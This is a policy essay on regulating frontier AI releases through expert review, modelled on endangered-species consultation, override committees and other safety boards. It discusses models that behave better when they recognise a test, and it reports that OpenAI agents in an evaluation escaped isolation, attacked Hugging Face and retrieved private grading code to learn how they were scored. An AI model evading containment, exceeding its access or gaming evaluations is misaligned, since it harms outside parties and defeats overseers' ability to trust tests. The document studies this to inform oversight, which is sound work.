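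A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested can make test results misleading. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that special training had cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert, forbidden actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that such reasoning made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Similarly, when Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, misbehaviour increased in some cases.

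By February 2026 the problem had stopped an outside reviewer, Apollo, from reaching a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no flagrant misconduct in early testing, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought it could learn little without much more work. A law would need to specify what happens after an inconclusive result. Deployment would probably go ahead under the lobster ruling's approach, whereas a regulator could refuse it under a licensing law.

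A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is, if it treats the artificial scenario as a story and plays the villain. Evidence from real use avoids both errors, so a finding should give it more weight. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which is stronger evidence than any simulation, but it came only after the harm was done.

A bill described by the Office of Representative Whitesides would add to federal evaluations a direct test of whether a model can do AI research on its own, and would let evaluators ask developers how much of that work they complete without human review. This information would give useful warning, but the ability to do research is not itself one of the harms in the FRONTIER Act. A reviewer who wanted to stop a model on this ground would still have to connect that ability to something like an escape from control.

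### When most alarms are false

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose 1 model in 100 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 models, 10 are dangerous and the test flags 9 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so only 9 of roughly 59 adverse findings, or about 15%, are correct.

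A reviewer with only this test could not conclude that a flagged model was more likely than not to be dangerous. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would confirm about 8 of the 9 dangerous models and only 2 or 3 of the 50 harmless ones, so about 77% of the confirmed findings would be correct. However, requiring both tests to flag a model would miss about 2 in 10 dangerous models, compared with 1 in 10 for the first test alone.

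AI tests are unlikely to be fully independent of each other, because evaluators often use similar questions and share assumptions about what counts as dangerous. If the second test repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only about 25% of the confirmed findings would be correct. Following a written test with a laboratory trial or an examination of the model's internal workings would therefore be better than following it with another written test.

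These error rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The share of findings that are correct depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If they made up 10% of those tested, two thirds of the findings from a single test would be correct, which is a reason to review only the most capable models. Findings become less reliable when dangerous models recognize that they are being tested. If this halved the share of dangerous models that the test caught, only about 8% of findings in the original example would be correct, and more than half of the dangerous models would pass.

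A finding that is probably wrong can still justify action, if the action is cheap compared with the danger. Suppose each model would bring $10 billion of benefits, and a dangerous one would cause $100 billion of harm on average. Conditions on its use would remove 80% of the harm and 20% of the benefits. The expected net results are:

| Evidence | Chance that the model is dangerous | Release freely | Release with conditions | Refuse |
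|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test flags it | 15% | –$5 billion | +$5 billion | $0 |
| Two independent tests flag it | 77% | –$67 billion | –$7 billion | $0 |
| The first flags it, the second clears it | 2% | +$8.1 billion | +$7.6 billion | $0 |

After one test indicates danger, approval with conditions is the best choice. Refusal becomes the best choice only after the second test confirms the danger. A law that allowed only approval or refusal would force the reviewer into a worse decision in the most common case. Conditions also let officials learn from how a restricted model performs and then relax or tighten the limits.

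The argument fails for the largest disasters. If a dangerous model would cause $1 trillion of harm, a single alarm is enough to make refusal better than conditional approval, unless the conditions remove about 95% of the harm. The argument also fails when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, because users can strip out most safeguards. Current tests will often be wrong, as opponents of licensing say, but this supports temporary, adjustable restrictions better than it supports having none.

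### Drafting the conditions

The FRONTIER Act already allows an emergency order to apply only to particular users, purposes or channels of access, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. The order must also describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. In June 2026, such an order might have restricted the coding requests that worried officials and left the rest of Fable 5 available.

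For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, a reasonable and prudent alternative might keep the weights on the developer's servers and add the following terms:

- For the first 30 days, the developer gives access only to 200 organisations that it has vetted.
- It turns off fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further.
- After general release, only laboratories whose identity it has checked can use the advanced biology functions.
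- It monitors use for attempts to get around the filters, and reports successful ones to the reviewer within 72 hours.
- It repeats the biology tests before any upgrade that might affect the result.

Endangered species law offers a model for staged release. Where a statute lets an agency carry out a project in steps, the Code of Federal Regulations allows biologists to give an opinion on one step at a time. The agency must keep gathering data and still may not make irreversible commitments, and the whole project must be reasonably likely to comply. Under similar rules, a developer could open a model to more customers in stages, but could not publish the weights as an early stage, because it could never take them back.

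According to Environmental Science Associates' *Recent Developments Under FESA Section 7* (2026), project sponsors should expect pressure after the March 2026 ruling to make promised protections binding earlier. For AI, the reviewer could test the filters the developer intends to use and require the developer to keep them running as a condition of release.

Permitted harm is harder to copy. Biologists can allow a dam to kill a certain number of fish, but no legislature would authorise an AI company to contribute to a certain number of deaths. AI rules could instead limit a substitute measure, as the rules for species do. When biologists cannot practically count the animals a project harms, they may limit something else, such as the area of habitat lost. They must explain how the substitute relates to the harm and set a clear point at which the project has exceeded the limit.

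A reviewer of AI models could set a limit on the share of dangerous requests that get past a model's filters. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, testers would need to make about 3,000 attempts in a row without one getting through to be 95% confident that the model met it. That result would hold only for the kinds of attack they tried, and determined attackers will invent others.

A favourable finding would also have to lapse when the facts changed. The main triggers could be these:

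- dangerous requests get through more often than the limit allows;
- someone steals the weights, the developer loses control of the model, or researchers discover a serious new way around its safeguards;
- the developer trains the model further, connects it to powerful new tools or plans to release its weights;
- another model changes the baseline, for instance because a free rival now gives the same help.

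A change in the baseline could work in the developer's favour, since a restriction that no longer protects anyone should end.

Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act normally extend to modified versions of a model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. The bill also requires a new public report after a "substantial modification", but it defines that as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as new features, new fine-tuning options or the release of weights. Further training that made a model much better at biology but left the product looking the same might not qualify, unless officials treated the result as a new model. An AI consultation law should expressly name increases in capability.

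Repeating the whole review after every update would be impractical. A developer could instead run a short screening test each time and return to the reviewer only if the score rose by more than a set amount. The test would need a low rate of false alarms. If a developer updated a model 50 times a year and the test wrongly flagged 5% of harmless updates, there would be two or three unnecessary reviews a year. At a rate of 0.5%, there would be about one every four years.

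## When review should start, how long it may take and what happens if it is late

A thorough test of an AI model can take months, and by then the developer may have its next model ready. A consultation law therefore needs a time limit and a rule for what the developer may do if the reviewer misses it.

### Official limits and actual waits

Under the Endangered Species Act, formal consultation should end within 90 days. The biologists reviewing the project then have 45 days to deliver their opinion, 135 days in total. If a company has applied for a permit, the agencies need its consent to extend formal consultation by more than 60 days. In an informal consultation, the biologists have 60 days to say in writing whether they agree that a project is unlikely to harm a species, according to eCFR's *Subpart B—Consultation Procedures*. The parties can extend this deadline to 120 days at most.

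Most reviews by the Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS) finish sooner. *Testimony of Ya-Wei Li* (2017) reported median durations of 13 days for informal consultations and 62 days for formal ones between 2008 and 2015. About 20% of the formal consultations took more than 135 days, many with an agreed extension.

The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) is much slower than the FWS. Evansen, Li and Malcom (2020), in *Same law, diverging practice*, noted that it finished 30% of its formal consultations within 135 days, compared with 80% at the FWS. But its reviews may be more careful. Evansen and colleagues scored more than 120 consultations on Florida sea turtles against the agencies' own handbook, and NMFS's were 1.4 times as likely to have higher scores for completeness. In some informal cases, the FWS's South Florida office had put a sticker of consent on the request and written no analysis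 of its own.

The scorers knew which agency had written each document, and a complete document can still be wrong. Even so, the stickers show that a reviewer can meet a deadline with little actual review. The FWS handles far more consultations than NMFS on similar funding, and an understaffed AI institute under pressure might also meet its deadlines by reviewing less thoroughly.

The official durations also leave out time before the clock starts. NOAA Fisheries (NMFS) counts its 135 days from the date it has all the information it needs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Consultation Regulations of the Endangered Species Act (ESA)*, acting agencies often think consultation began earlier and are frustrated by repeated requests for data. FWS staff told Taylor, Webb and Puig-Williams (*Protecting Species or Hindering Energy Development*, 2016) that preliminary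 talks can last 18 months or more, and the agencies generally keep no record of that time. Nossaman's lawyers said the FWS can keep formal consultation short by deciding when it begins. The 62-day median therefore shows that the formal stage is usually quick, but it doesn't measure a company's total wait.

Bowen and colleagues measured how long the reactor safeguards committee took to issue its report after the NRC staff's advanced safety report. The average was 2.4 months for early site permits and 2.5 months for licences that cover both construction and operation. The committee took 3.1 months for Kairos Power's Hermes reactor, but only 1.4 months for a second project with the same type of reactor. At Grand Gulf, where the committee asked for more work on explosion risks, its review accounted for 16 to 24% of total licensing time.

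Each committee report cost roughly $183,000 to $245,000, based on the committee's annual budget divided by the number of reports. This estimate excludes the time NRC staff and applicants spend answering the committee, which may cost as much or more.

The committee's 2.5 months looks like a small share of licensing time partly because nuclear licensing is so slow. The combined licences took 85 months on average. If an AI developer released a major model every six months, a review of the same length would take up more than 40% of the time between releases.

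The FDA takes longer than either the biologists or the reactor committee. It aims to decide 90% of standard applications for drugs with new active ingredients within ten months of accepting them, and 90% of priority applications within six. Accepting an application can take another 60 days.

Little is publicly known about how long AI institutes have with a model before release. When the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, they called the findings preliminary and said their access before release had been limited. The 30 days in the White House's June 2026 executive order are only a maximum, and the August framework was still secret when CBS News reported on it in September, so outsiders cannot tell what periods the companies have accepted. Anthropic's figure of "thousands of hours" of testing on Fable 5 does not show how long the testing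 lasted, because 20 people working 40-hour weeks would put in 3,000 hours in less than four weeks.

### When the reviewer misses the deadline

The usual choice is between default clearance, which lets the action go ahead, and continued prohibition, which makes the acting party keep waiting. Existing rules and current proposals use both:

| Review | Time limit | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|
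| Informal species consultation | 60 days, or up to 120 by agreement | The agency still needs the biologists' written agreement |
| Formal species consultation | 90 days, plus 45 to deliver the opinion | The agency must still ensure that it does not jeopardise a species |
| FDA approval of a new drug | Goal of 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs | The drug stays off the market |
| First human trial of a new drug | 30 days | The trial may begin |
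| June 2026 executive order | Up to 30 days of access | The developer may release the model |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A period for Congress to set | The developer may release the model |

If deployment stays prohibited when a review runs late, the developer has a strong reason to submit complete information early. It may also accept conditions it considers pointless to get an answer. The reviewer has much less reason to hurry, because delay harms the developer and its customers rather than the reviewer.

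Default clearance reverses these incentives. The reviewer has to concentrate on the most worrying models, while the developer can gain by answering questions slowly or submitting several models at once. The reviewer can respond by declaring applications incomplete. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing thalidomide, kept it off the American market this way, but only because she was unusually stubborn. An AI law could limit such tactics on both sides by giving the reviewer a week to say what is missing from an application, and by pausing the review period while the developer has questions to answer.

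The wildlife agencies briefly tried default clearance themselves. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2009, an acting agency could proceed if the biologists failed to answer its request for informal agreement within 60 days, or 120 with an extension. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit quoted by the Congressional Research Service argued that harmful projects would go ahead merely because the biologists lacked "adequate time or resources". The fear was reasonable, since the FWS had received 26,762 requests for informal consultation in 2006. The Obama administration withdrew the rule on 4 May, before anyone could learn much from it. The first Trump administration brought back the 60-day limit in 2019, but without default clearance.

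The FDA still uses default clearance for first human trials. A company may start 30 days after it files its plan unless the agency objects. This is tolerable because few people take the drug at that stage and the FDA can halt the trial at any time. The same reasoning would support default clearance for an AI model that a developer offers to a few vetted customers from its own servers, but not for a model that anyone can download.

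OpenAI's blueprint makes no such distinction. In her review for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan objected that clearing models by default when a review is late would weaken the requirement most when CAISI was most overloaded. She suggested funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. Default clearance would do less harm under the blueprint than under a binding law, because CAISI could not stop the model anyway. But the public would lose a warning that might have persuaded the developer to wait.

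A law can also require the reviewer to decide on the evidence it has, as the species biologists must if the acting agency refuses an extension. The burden of proof would then determine who benefits from an unfinished test.

Another approach is to penalise the reviewer for delay. Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to enforce its deadlines by capping the hourly fees it charges companies. If an AI institute did not depend on fees, Congress would need a different penalty.

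The 2026 bills cover how long the government may stop a model in more detail than how long it may study one. The 45-day and 90-day orders in the July FRONTIER Act expire automatically, so a suspended model returns to the market if the Commerce Secretary does nothing. This resembles default clearance, except that officials have already found a danger. If a law requires approval, as the MONITOR Act would, a model stays off the market when officials do nothing, unless the law provides otherwise.

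If a review is late, a reasonable compromise would be to give the reviewer one short extension, with a public explanation of the delay. If the review is still unfinished after that, the developer could offer the model to vetted customers only. This would limit the developer's losses from the delay without treating an unfinished review as a favourable one.

### How many teams the reviewer needs

Any of these rules will work badly if the reviewer cannot keep up. Suppose an institute receives 30 models a year and spends four weeks on each, on average. One team can finish 13 reviews in a 52-week year. Two teams can finish 26, so the backlog grows by four models a year. Three teams can finish 39, which looks like plenty, but developers would still wait almost as long for a review to start as for the review itself:

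| Teams | Share of time each team is busy | Average wait before review starts | Models that wait more than four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all |
| 3 | 77% | 3.5 weeks | 30% |
| 4 | 58% | 0.6 weeks | 5% |

Models have to wait because they arrive at irregular intervals and some reviews run long. The calculation uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that models arrive at random, review times vary widely around the four-week average, and any team can take the next model in line. If every review took exactly four weeks, the average waits would be about half as long. The waits would be longer than calculated if developers submitted models in clusters, which is likely when companies try to match each other's releases.

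With three teams and default clearance after four weeks, about nine of the 30 models would go on sale before anyone had started to examine them. With four teams, one or two would. Both figures assume that the institute finishes every review, even if the model has already been released. Three teams would also have little time to spare for harder tests, since the backlog would grow without limit if the average review took more than 5.2 weeks.

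The fourth team would save developers a combined 85 weeks of waiting a year. But each team would be idle 42% of the time, which a budget committee could easily mistake for waste. Funding alone may not be enough. Khan thought that even with $100 million a year, CAISI's main constraint would be hiring scarce experts, whom AI companies can pay more, and setting up classified computing.

The institute could also reduce the work per model. The FWS sometimes reviews a whole programme of similar projects at once. Li reported that formal reviews of such programmes took a median of 82 days, but later formal reviews of individual projects under them took 24 days instead of the usual 62. At those speeds, the approach saves time from about the third project onwards. Evansen and colleagues found that some of the programme review's thoroughness also carried over to the later reviews. An AI institute could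 examine a developer's safeguards and test methods once, then check only what had changed in each new model. The risk is that it would rely on the old analysis after a model had gained an ability that the earlier review did not cover.

### Public release, internal use or the end of training

Most proposals tie the review to public release, which is easy to identify and is when the most people gain access. But a developer may run a model inside the company for months beforehand, and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 showed that such internal work can harm outsiders.

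The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation and were less interested in stealing the answers. OpenAI also reported, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), that on 19 July five agents had run commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

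None of this required a customer to have access to the agents, and a check of the finished product might not have covered how OpenAI ran its tests. The White House completed its voluntary framework only weeks after rogue agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Yet the access period in the June order counts back from the day a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners, so it does little about accidents during earlier testing.

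Moving the trigger for review to internal use would help, but the reviewer also has to run dangerous tests, and the UK institute had a containment failure of its own that summer. The law should require a separate check of the test environment before anyone, including the government, lets highly capable agents try to hack something. Inspectors could look at the network connections, the number of agents and the means of shutting them down. The check could be quick because they would not need a finished model.

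"Internal use" also needs a definition, because engineers in some sense use every model as soon as they try it. A workable trigger might be when a model can act without a person approving each step, or can reach the internet or the company's main code. The SAFE AI draft would require testing before internal use. OpenAI's blueprint would require evaluation only for public release, but it concedes that evaluations tied to deployment may not show governments enough. It proposes periodic assessments by outside organisations that would also cover a developer's most capable internal systems.

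A review at the end of training would start before the company had come to rely on the model. But training has no clear end, because developers keep adjusting the model, and the filters that will protect the public version may not exist yet. A reviewer at that stage could measure what the model can do but could not judge the finished product.

Endangered species law allows review to start early without making the first opinion final. A company that expects to need a federal permit can ask for "early consultation" before it applies, if it has a definite plan that it intends to carry out. The biologists then give a preliminary opinion. Once the company applies, the biologists have 45 days to confirm that opinion or to ask for a full consultation because the plan or the evidence has changed significantly.

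An AI law could divide the work in a similar way. The reviewer would test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use and issue a preliminary finding. Before public release, it would test the safeguards and anything the developer had changed since the first review. Each major model would need two reviews, but the one that delays public release would be shorter.

### Steps that nobody can undo

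An agency may be tempted to press ahead with a project during consultation so that the outcome no longer matters. Once it has built half a dam, it can argue that it is too late to move it. To address this, section 7(d) of the Endangered Species Act bars both the agency and any permit applicant, once consultation starts, from making an "irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources" that would rule out a safer alternative. The agency could go on surveying the dam site, for example, but could not pour the foundations.

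The ban lasts until the agency has met its duty to avoid jeopardy, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), so it does not lapse if the biologists are late. The statute, reproduced in U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation*, also makes compliance a condition of an exemption.

An agency cannot gain by skipping consultation either. In a 1994 case, available on Justia, timber, grazing and road projects were going ahead in national forests under plans on which the Forest Service had not consulted. A lower court had read section 7(d) as allowing the projects to continue. A federal appeals court called this a mistake and told the lower court to reconsider whether the projects were irreversible commitments that it had to stop. An AI law would need the same principle, or a developer that never submitted its model would have more freedom than one that did.

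For AI, the clearest irreversible step is publishing a model's weights. After that, a reviewer can no longer usefully propose identity checks, monitoring or a limited release. Giving the weights to a partner who is free to pass them on has nearly the same effect. A closed release can also do harm before the developer restricts it, so a rule like section 7(d) would have to supplement the ordinary requirement to wait for review, not replace it.

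Such a rule would still let a developer train a model, because a trained model can be released with stronger filters or to fewer customers. But by the time a release review starts, the developer has already spent the money on training. Justice Douglas worried in the Fermi reactor case that regulators would find it hard to refuse a company that had already spent millions, and his worry applies at least as strongly here. Congress could reduce the pressure a little by also barring contracts that penalise a developer for delaying a release or accepting the reviewer's conditions.

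Even if a missed deadline lets the developer offer the model in other ways, the ban on publishing its weights should continue. This would be hard on companies whose whole business is open models, since delays at an understaffed reviewer would hurt them most. They should at least be able to ask a judge to order the reviewer to decide, as companies already can when a federal agency delays unreasonably.

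## Who may override an adverse finding, and on what terms

If a reviewer concludes that a model is too dangerous to release as planned, the law must specify whether anyone may allow the release anyway. The Endangered Species Act, as Congress passed it in 1973, gave nobody the power to override a jeopardy finding. Congress added an override in 1978, after the Act's protection of the snail darter, a three-inch fish, blocked the nearly finished Tellico Dam.

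### Tellico Dam

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal development agency, had almost completed Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River when the Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that the reservoir would jeopardise the snail darter. At the time, nobody had found the fish anywhere else. The government had spent more than $100 million on the project.

In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (June 1978), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that TVA could not finish the dam. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost", so judges had no authority to weigh the dam's value against the fish. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, expected Congress to amend the Act.

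That November, Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, a group of senior officials who can exempt a project from the ban on jeopardizing listed species. It soon became known as the "God Squad". Kranz (2026) notes in *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* that Congress also gave Tellico special treatment by exempting the dam automatically if the committee missed a deadline.

The committee met the deadline and unanimously refused the exemption in early 1979. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser and a member of the committee, pointed out that the dam's benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing it. Later that year Congress exempted the dam in a spending bill, and TVA filled the reservoir. The snail darter survived in rivers where biologists had moved it and in other places where they later found it.

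No AI statute could stop Congress from overriding experts by passing a new law. But Tellico's supporters had to win votes in both chambers and get the president's signature, which is much harder than persuading one official.

### The committee and its tests

The committee has six permanent members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). The Interior secretary chairs it. The other five are the Army and Agriculture secretaries, the president's chief economic adviser, and the heads of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency. The president also appoints a member from each affected state. The state members share one vote, so there are at most seven votes, and an exemption needs five.

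The acting agency, a state governor or a company that needs a federal permit can apply. The secretary of the Interior or of Commerce first checks that the applicant consulted the biologists in good faith and made no irreversible commitments in the meantime. An administrative law judge then holds a public hearing, and the secretary sends the committee a report. The committee must grant the exemption if the project passes four tests:

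1. No reasonable and prudent alternative exists.
2. The project's benefits clearly outweigh those of any other course that would conserve the species, and the project is in the public interest.
3. The project matters regionally or nationally.
4. Neither the agency nor the permit applicant made a forbidden irreversible commitment.

The committee must also impose reasonable measures to limit the damage, at the applicant's expense.

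The committee granted its first exemption in early 1979, to Greyrocks Dam in Wyoming, which threatened whooping cranes downstream. The builders had agreed to limit their water use and pay for a fund to maintain the birds' habitat.

The second exemption was more contentious. The Fish and Wildlife Service had found that 52 planned timber sales in Oregon would jeopardise the northern spotted owl, and the Bureau of Land Management sought exemptions for 44 of them. In May 1992 the committee voted 5–2 to exempt 13 of those, the narrowest margin the law allows.

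Environmental groups sued, alleging that the White House had privately lobbied committee members. A federal appeals court held that the rules against secret contacts applied to the committee and ordered a hearing to find out what had been said. The bureau then dropped the sales, so the court never decided whether the exemption was lawful. Greyrocks is therefore the only project that went ahead under the ordinary procedure.

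### The Gulf of Mexico exemption

The committee did not meet again until 31 March 2026, when it exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. It acted on section 7(j), a previously unused clause under which the committee "shall grant an exemption" if the secretary of defense finds it necessary for national security.

The adverse finding concerned Rice's whale, a species of which about 50 survive. In May 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) concluded that ships serving the oil industry were likely to hit and kill enough whales to jeopardise the species. It proposed an alternative that relied mainly on developing technology to help ships avoid the whales. The companies had been following the alternative and other protective measures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026),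 so the finding had not stopped the drilling.

Environmental groups had challenged the opinion in court for underestimating the danger, as had Louisiana and the oil industry for exaggerating it. In January 2026 the Interior Department, which regulates offshore drilling, told the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, that the litigation threatened to halt production. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, adopted this argument in a letter and findings on 13 March (Department of War, 2026).

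Hegseth's findings concerned the risk that a court might throw out the opinion. Companies would then lose their legal protection for accidentally killing whales, and the government could not approve new work. He accepted that no halt was under way, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, but he thought national security required removing the risk at once, "rather than waiting to see if it materializes". The United States was then at war with Iran, which had disrupted world oil supplies. Hegseth told the committee, "It's about our ability to power our military and protect our nation" (The Washington Times, 2026).

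In August 2024 a federal court in Maryland threw out the previous opinion on Gulf drilling. *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision* (Noe, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the judge delayed the ruling's effect so that NMFS could write a replacement. After an extension, the old opinion was due to lapse on 21 May 2025, and NMFS issued the new one the day before. This supports Hegseth's claim that lawsuits could endanger production, but it also shows that the judge took care to avoid a shutdown.

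The committee voted unanimously for the exemption 18 days after Hegseth's letter. Members generally thought the law gave them no discretion to refuse. In 1991–92, the timber sales had taken nearly eight months to get from application to vote. Wyner (2026), in *Don't let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species*, an appeal for the campaign group Earthjustice Action, wrote that the meeting lasted 15 minutes. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, whose own department was the acting party, chaired the committee.

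The order, published in the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), rests on the opening words of section 7(j), "notwithstanding any other provision of this chapter". The committee concluded that these words removed the need for an application, the four tests and the duty to impose mitigation. The exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued until about 2029. NMFS had assessed each lease over a projected life of 40 years, so a finding made during a war in 2026 could still excuse companies from the Act in the late 2060s.

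It is unclear how much protection the whales still have. The order keeps the protective measures already in the government's drilling programme, but the Harvard programme could not tell how anyone would enforce them under the Act. Noe and colleagues, who advise oil companies, thought the measures required under the Act no longer had legal force. They warned their clients that the separate Marine Mammal Protection Act still applies and has no comparable override.

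### The lawsuits

In late June the Maryland court dismissed the environmental groups' challenge to the 2025 opinion because the exemption had made it moot. Judge Deborah Boardman ruled from the bench, according to *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (Farah, 2026). The override therefore also ended the court's review of whether the biologists had underestimated the danger.

Opponents have challenged the exemption itself in two sets of cases, one of which consists of three lawsuits in the federal district court in Washington. In one of these lawsuits, the Center for Biological Diversity argues that the existence of litigation is not a rational basis for a security exemption, and that the same reasoning could apply to any lawsuit (Bloomberg Law, *Group Asks Court to Reverse ‘God Squad’ Exemption for Gulf Oil*, 2026). Plaintiffs represented by Earthjustice in another point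 out that Gulf production was at record levels with the protections in place.

The government wants the Washington court to dismiss these suits without considering such arguments. The Justice Department argued in *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* (2026) that only the appeals courts may review an exemption. The environmental group NRDC (2026) replied that this rule does not apply because the committee exceeded its powers. Both sides in the Center's case had finished arguing this question by 29 June, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Center For Biological Diversity v. Burgum* listed no decision on it as of 24 October.

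The other cases are in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, which got them partly by chance. NRDC had filed in Washington, and an industry group filed in the Fifth Circuit ten days later. When petitions arrive in two appeals courts within ten days of a decision, a judicial panel picks one at random. Opponents argued that the industry group had filed too late. In the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration of Consolidation Order*, the judges called part of the dispute "something of a close call" but kept the cases in the Fifth Circuit.

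No court appears to have ruled on whether the exemption is lawful. House Democrats led by Don Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI draft, have introduced a bill to reverse the exemption.

### Overrides that work by written reasons

Two American safety boards give advice that a cabinet secretary can reject only by explaining why. Neither board can stop anything, so rejecting its advice is a weaker kind of override than an exemption. But both have been making officials respond to expert advice for decades.

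The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, reviews safety at the plants that make and maintain nuclear weapons. The energy secretary has 45 days to accept or reject each of its formal recommendations. If the secretary rejects one, the board can reaffirm or revise it, and the secretary must then make a final decision, publish the reasons and send them to Congress. When the board sees an imminent or severe danger, the president decides whether to accept the recommendation.

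Energy secretaries have accepted, at least in part, most of the roughly 60 recommendations the board has issued. Outright refusals are rare, but in 2019 the department declined a recommendation about tritium plants in South Carolina because it thought its existing work was enough.

The department may accept a recommendation and still not carry it out. In 1994 the board urged the department to stabilise plutonium and other dangerous materials left over from weapons production. The department agreed but fell so far behind that the board issued a second recommendation on the subject in 2000.

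The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent more. The transportation secretary must reply within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to the department, and must give detailed reasons for refusing any part of it. The board has long reported that recipients, including manufacturers and states, adopt more than 80% of its recommendations, though some take many years to act. The board began calling for automatic train control after a collision in 1969, but Congress did not require it until 2008.

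A refusal to follow an expert body's advice can be reasonable. The US National Transportation Safety Board wanted airlines to put children under two in their own safety seats. In 2005 the Federal Aviation Administration declined to require this because it expected some families to drive rather than buy another ticket, and driving is more dangerous than flying. The board disputed the analysis, but the disagreement was public, so people could judge the evidence themselves.

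| Override | Who decides | What the decision-maker must explain | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endangered species, ordinary procedure | Committee, with five votes | How the project passes four tests | Two exemptions and one refusal |
| Endangered species, national security | Defense secretary, whose finding the committee must accept | That the exemption is necessary | One exemption |
| Nuclear weapons plants | Energy secretary | Reasons for refusal, to the public and Congress | Outright refusals are rare |
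| Transport safety | Transportation secretary | Detailed reasons for refusal | Somewhat under a fifth of advice to all recipients goes unadopted |

An official who overrides a finding on national security grounds can still be required to explain the decision. The law on the nuclear board lets the energy secretary decline a recommendation that would interfere with maintaining the weapons stockpile, but the secretary must report the decision to the president and Congress. Section 7(j), as applied to offshore oil, requires less explanation than this.

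### The case for a broad override

Some emergencies would not leave time for a hearing. Suppose foreign hackers are shutting down hospitals, and a new model can find the flaws they are exploiting faster than any released model can, but the reviewer has found that it could also help someone make a pathogen. A president might reasonably want defenders to have the model within hours, and might not be able to reveal all the intelligence behind that decision.

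A reviewer that considers only danger will sometimes block a model whose benefits outweigh its risks. Even a good test produces many false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Unlike the experts, a president who overrides them recklessly can be voted out.

An override may also protect the law itself, since a rule without exceptions can provoke Congress into changing it within months, as Tellico shows. Experts may also be more willing to report a danger if their finding does not automatically impose a ban. The evidence for this is weak, since the Fish and Wildlife Service found jeopardy only twice in more than seven years even though the committee could have overruled it.

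### The case for a narrow one

An easy override gives a developer less reason to compromise. Suppose the reviewer's conditions would cost a developer $300 million in lost sales, and seeking an override would cost $20 million in legal fees. If the answer comes within days, the developer gains on average from applying whenever its chance of success is above about 7%. If it must keep the model off the market for months while it waits, losing another $150 million, its chance must be above about 57%. A slow procedure with strict tests therefore encourages developers to accept a safer version, whereas an 18-day procedure with a guaranteed result does not.

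The Gulf case also shows how broad a security argument can be. Hegseth had to show only that a court might one day halt oil production, not that protecting whales had already reduced it. Any AI company could argue that delay helps China, and any agency could argue that it needs the best available model. President Trump has already ordered the committee to meet at least quarterly, and Kranz notes that a 2025 order raised the possibility of security exemptions for the commercial space industry.

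Experience suggests that few projects need an override. The ordinary procedure has produced two exemptions in almost half a century, one of which the government never used. Exemptions are rare because biologists can nearly always find an alternative. AI reviewers might find one less often for open-weight releases.

On balance, the possibility of an emergency justifies letting officials override an adverse finding quickly, but not permanently or without giving reasons. An AI law could allow a broad override for a few weeks and a narrow one after that.

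### Who would decide, and by what vote

Most current AI bills that would let the government stop a model give that power to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports. If its secretary could also override an adverse finding, that role might resemble Burgum's in the Gulf case. A committee could include the departments that would have to respond to a disaster, such as Health and Human Services for a pandemic and Homeland Security for a cyberattack.

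A five-vote rule helps only if the members are willing to disagree. The president can dismiss all six permanent members of the Endangered Species Committee, so a determined president can usually get five votes. Some members will still dissent, as two did in 1992, but that vote passed 5–2. Congress could reserve some seats for people the president does not choose, though this might raise constitutional problems. Without such seats, the tests, the published reasons and the expiry date would have to be the main checks on overrides.

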